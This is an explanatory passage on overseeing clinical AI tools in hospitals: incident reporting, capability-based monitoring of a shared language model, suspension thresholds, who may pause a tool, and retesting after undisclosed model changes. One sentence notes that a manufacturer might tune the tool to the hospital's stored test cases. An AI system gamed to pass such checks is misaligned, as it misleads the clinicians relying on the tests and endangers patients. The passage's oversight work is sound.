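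Incident reports show what happened to real patients, but they are incomplete. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, note that patients and families often detect harm first but rarely know that AI was involved in their care. Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to its ordinary incident form so that a clinical reviewer with knowledge of AI joins the investigation. The group also records near misses, such as a cisplatin draft that a pharmacist stopped. The invented hospital should not treat a drop in reports as proof of safety, because staff may have stopped filing them. *NAIL-G*, a framework for nurses' use of AI, suggests also tracking how long the organisation takes to act on each report, and a long delay is a problem even when there are few reports.

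### Capability-based monitoring

A hospital may use one language model for several jobs, such as summarising cases for the tumour board, writing discharge letters and turning recorded consultations into notes. If a different department monitors each tool, a fault in the shared model can look like a minor problem to each department.

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes capability-based monitoring as a remedy. A capability is a general function, such as summarising, extracting facts or translating, that several tasks depend on. The hospital groups its error reports by capability as well as by task. In the paper's hypothetical example, staff occasionally report missing information in three kinds of summary. Analysts must combine the reports to see that the model leaves things out when the record exceeds a certain length. Shortening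 the input fixes all three tasks.

Invented figures show why combining reports helps. Suppose each of the three tools normally produces two reports of missing information a month, and one month each produces five. A single tool would produce five or more by chance about one month in 19, so a busy manager might reasonably ignore them. The three tools together would produce 15 or more, instead of the usual six, by chance about one month in 700. A tumour board with only 20 cases a week could learn of a fault from the combined reports before it had seen enough of its own cases to notice.

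The paper presents a framework but does not test it on hospital data. It proposes screening outputs automatically, partly with a second language model, and having people review the flagged cases. The second model needs checking too, since it may overlook the same omissions as the first. The method also works only where tools share a model or a weakness. For example, a failure to apply lung cancer guidelines would not show up in discharge letters. Kellogg and colleagues accept that some high-risk uses need their own monitoring. A hospital should therefore keep its checks on treatment drafts and add capability-based monitoring to them.

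### When to stop the tool, and who decides

Joyce and colleagues recommend setting safety thresholds before launch, together with a plan for pausing the tool and an alternative way of working while it is off. Their paper draws on a workshop and interviews with hospitals, developers and regulators, so it is expert advice rather than a test of what works. The case for deciding early is still strong. After a year of use, the people who would have to order a suspension may have grown used to the tool or spent money on it. The invented hospital's rule could be:

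| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A wrong draft contributes to a death or lasting injury | Stop the tool the same day |
| Two patients' drafts contain the same serious error within a month | Stop drafts for that treatment |
| Four or more drafts in a block of 100 are seriously wrong | Stop the tool until the cause is known |
| The manufacturer changes the model without notice | Stop the tool until it passes a retest |
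| The board fails a planted-error test | Decide every case before opening the draft |

If the tool's true error rate is 1%, a block of 100 drafts has about a 2% chance of containing four or more serious errors, so false alarms would be uncommon. If the rate has risen to 4%, the chance is 57% for one block and 82% for at least one of two blocks. These figures assume that someone recognises every wrong draft. If the board recognises only 40% of them, the chance of counting four or more falls to about 8% per block. An inattentive board would then keep using a bad tool for months because it recorded too few errors to raise an alarm. The hospital therefore needs the planted errors and the blind re-review as well as a count.

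Any member of the invented board should be able to set the tool aside for the rest of a meeting, including the nurse and the pharmacist, who may be the first to see a problem. The board's chair should be able to suspend the tool for the whole board without asking managers. If the chair campaigned to buy it, another senior clinician should hold this power. Joyce and colleagues similarly advise keeping the team that oversees a tool separate from the team that introduces it. The clinical safety officer should be able to suspend the tool across the hospital, and should be the only person who can approve its return.

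It should be easier to stop the tool than to restart it because leaving a faulty tool running is worse than suspending a sound one. Under the invented figures used earlier, a needless one-week suspension would add a little over two hours of preparation, plus 45 minutes of discussion for cases that the tool would have sent to a standard plan. A week's delay in stopping a faulty tool could expose 20 patients to it. Each person with the power to stop the tool needs a deputy, and the hospital should list who must be told about a suspension, including any other department that uses the same model.

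Suspending the tool is realistic only if the board can still work without it. Kellogg and colleagues recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI. The hypothetical board could hold one meeting in ten without the tool, which would also show each year how well the board performs alone. If the hospital has abolished the job of the person who used to prepare cases, the chair will have good reason not to stop the tool, even with the power to do so.

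### Retesting after a change

The hospital's acceptance criterion requires a new test of 773 cases for each new version of the tool. Each test takes about nine months, and a manufacturer may release several versions in that time. The contract should therefore let the hospital keep the approved version until a newer one passes. The hospital should also ask the manufacturer to identify any change that could affect patient safety, as Joyce and colleagues advise.

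Kellogg and colleagues warn that a hospital may not know when a supplier has altered a model. The invented hospital could run the same 50 stored cases through the tool every week and compare the drafts with earlier ones. A language model's output varies from run to run, so the hospital would first need to record how much the approved version's drafts differ on the same cases. If later drafts differed by more than that, the hospital would have reason to call the manufacturer. A good result on the stored cases could not replace the full test, partly because the manufacturer might eventually tune the tool to them.

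A guideline can also change while the software stays the same. A named oncologist should check for updates each month, correct the answers to the stored cases and block drafts for the affected patients until the tool has the new guideline. The planted errors should also change, because last year's errors no longer test members who have memorized them.

The results may also require a change to the error limit. Suppose the hospital still allows 30 seriously wrong plans a year and its reviewers still spoil 2% of sound drafts. If they catch 70% of the wrong ones, the tool can make up to 35 serious errors per 1,000 drafts. If they catch 40%, it can make only 17. The hospital's existing limit of 1% is low enough in both cases, so it would protect patients even if review were fairly careless. But if a manufacturer asked the hospital to accept 3% because "a clinician checks every draft", the safety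 of that limit would depend on the catch rate. Somebody would have to measure that rate, and measure it again when members leave or the meetings get shorter. The clinicians and patients who chose the original limit should see the measured catch rate before they agree to relax it.
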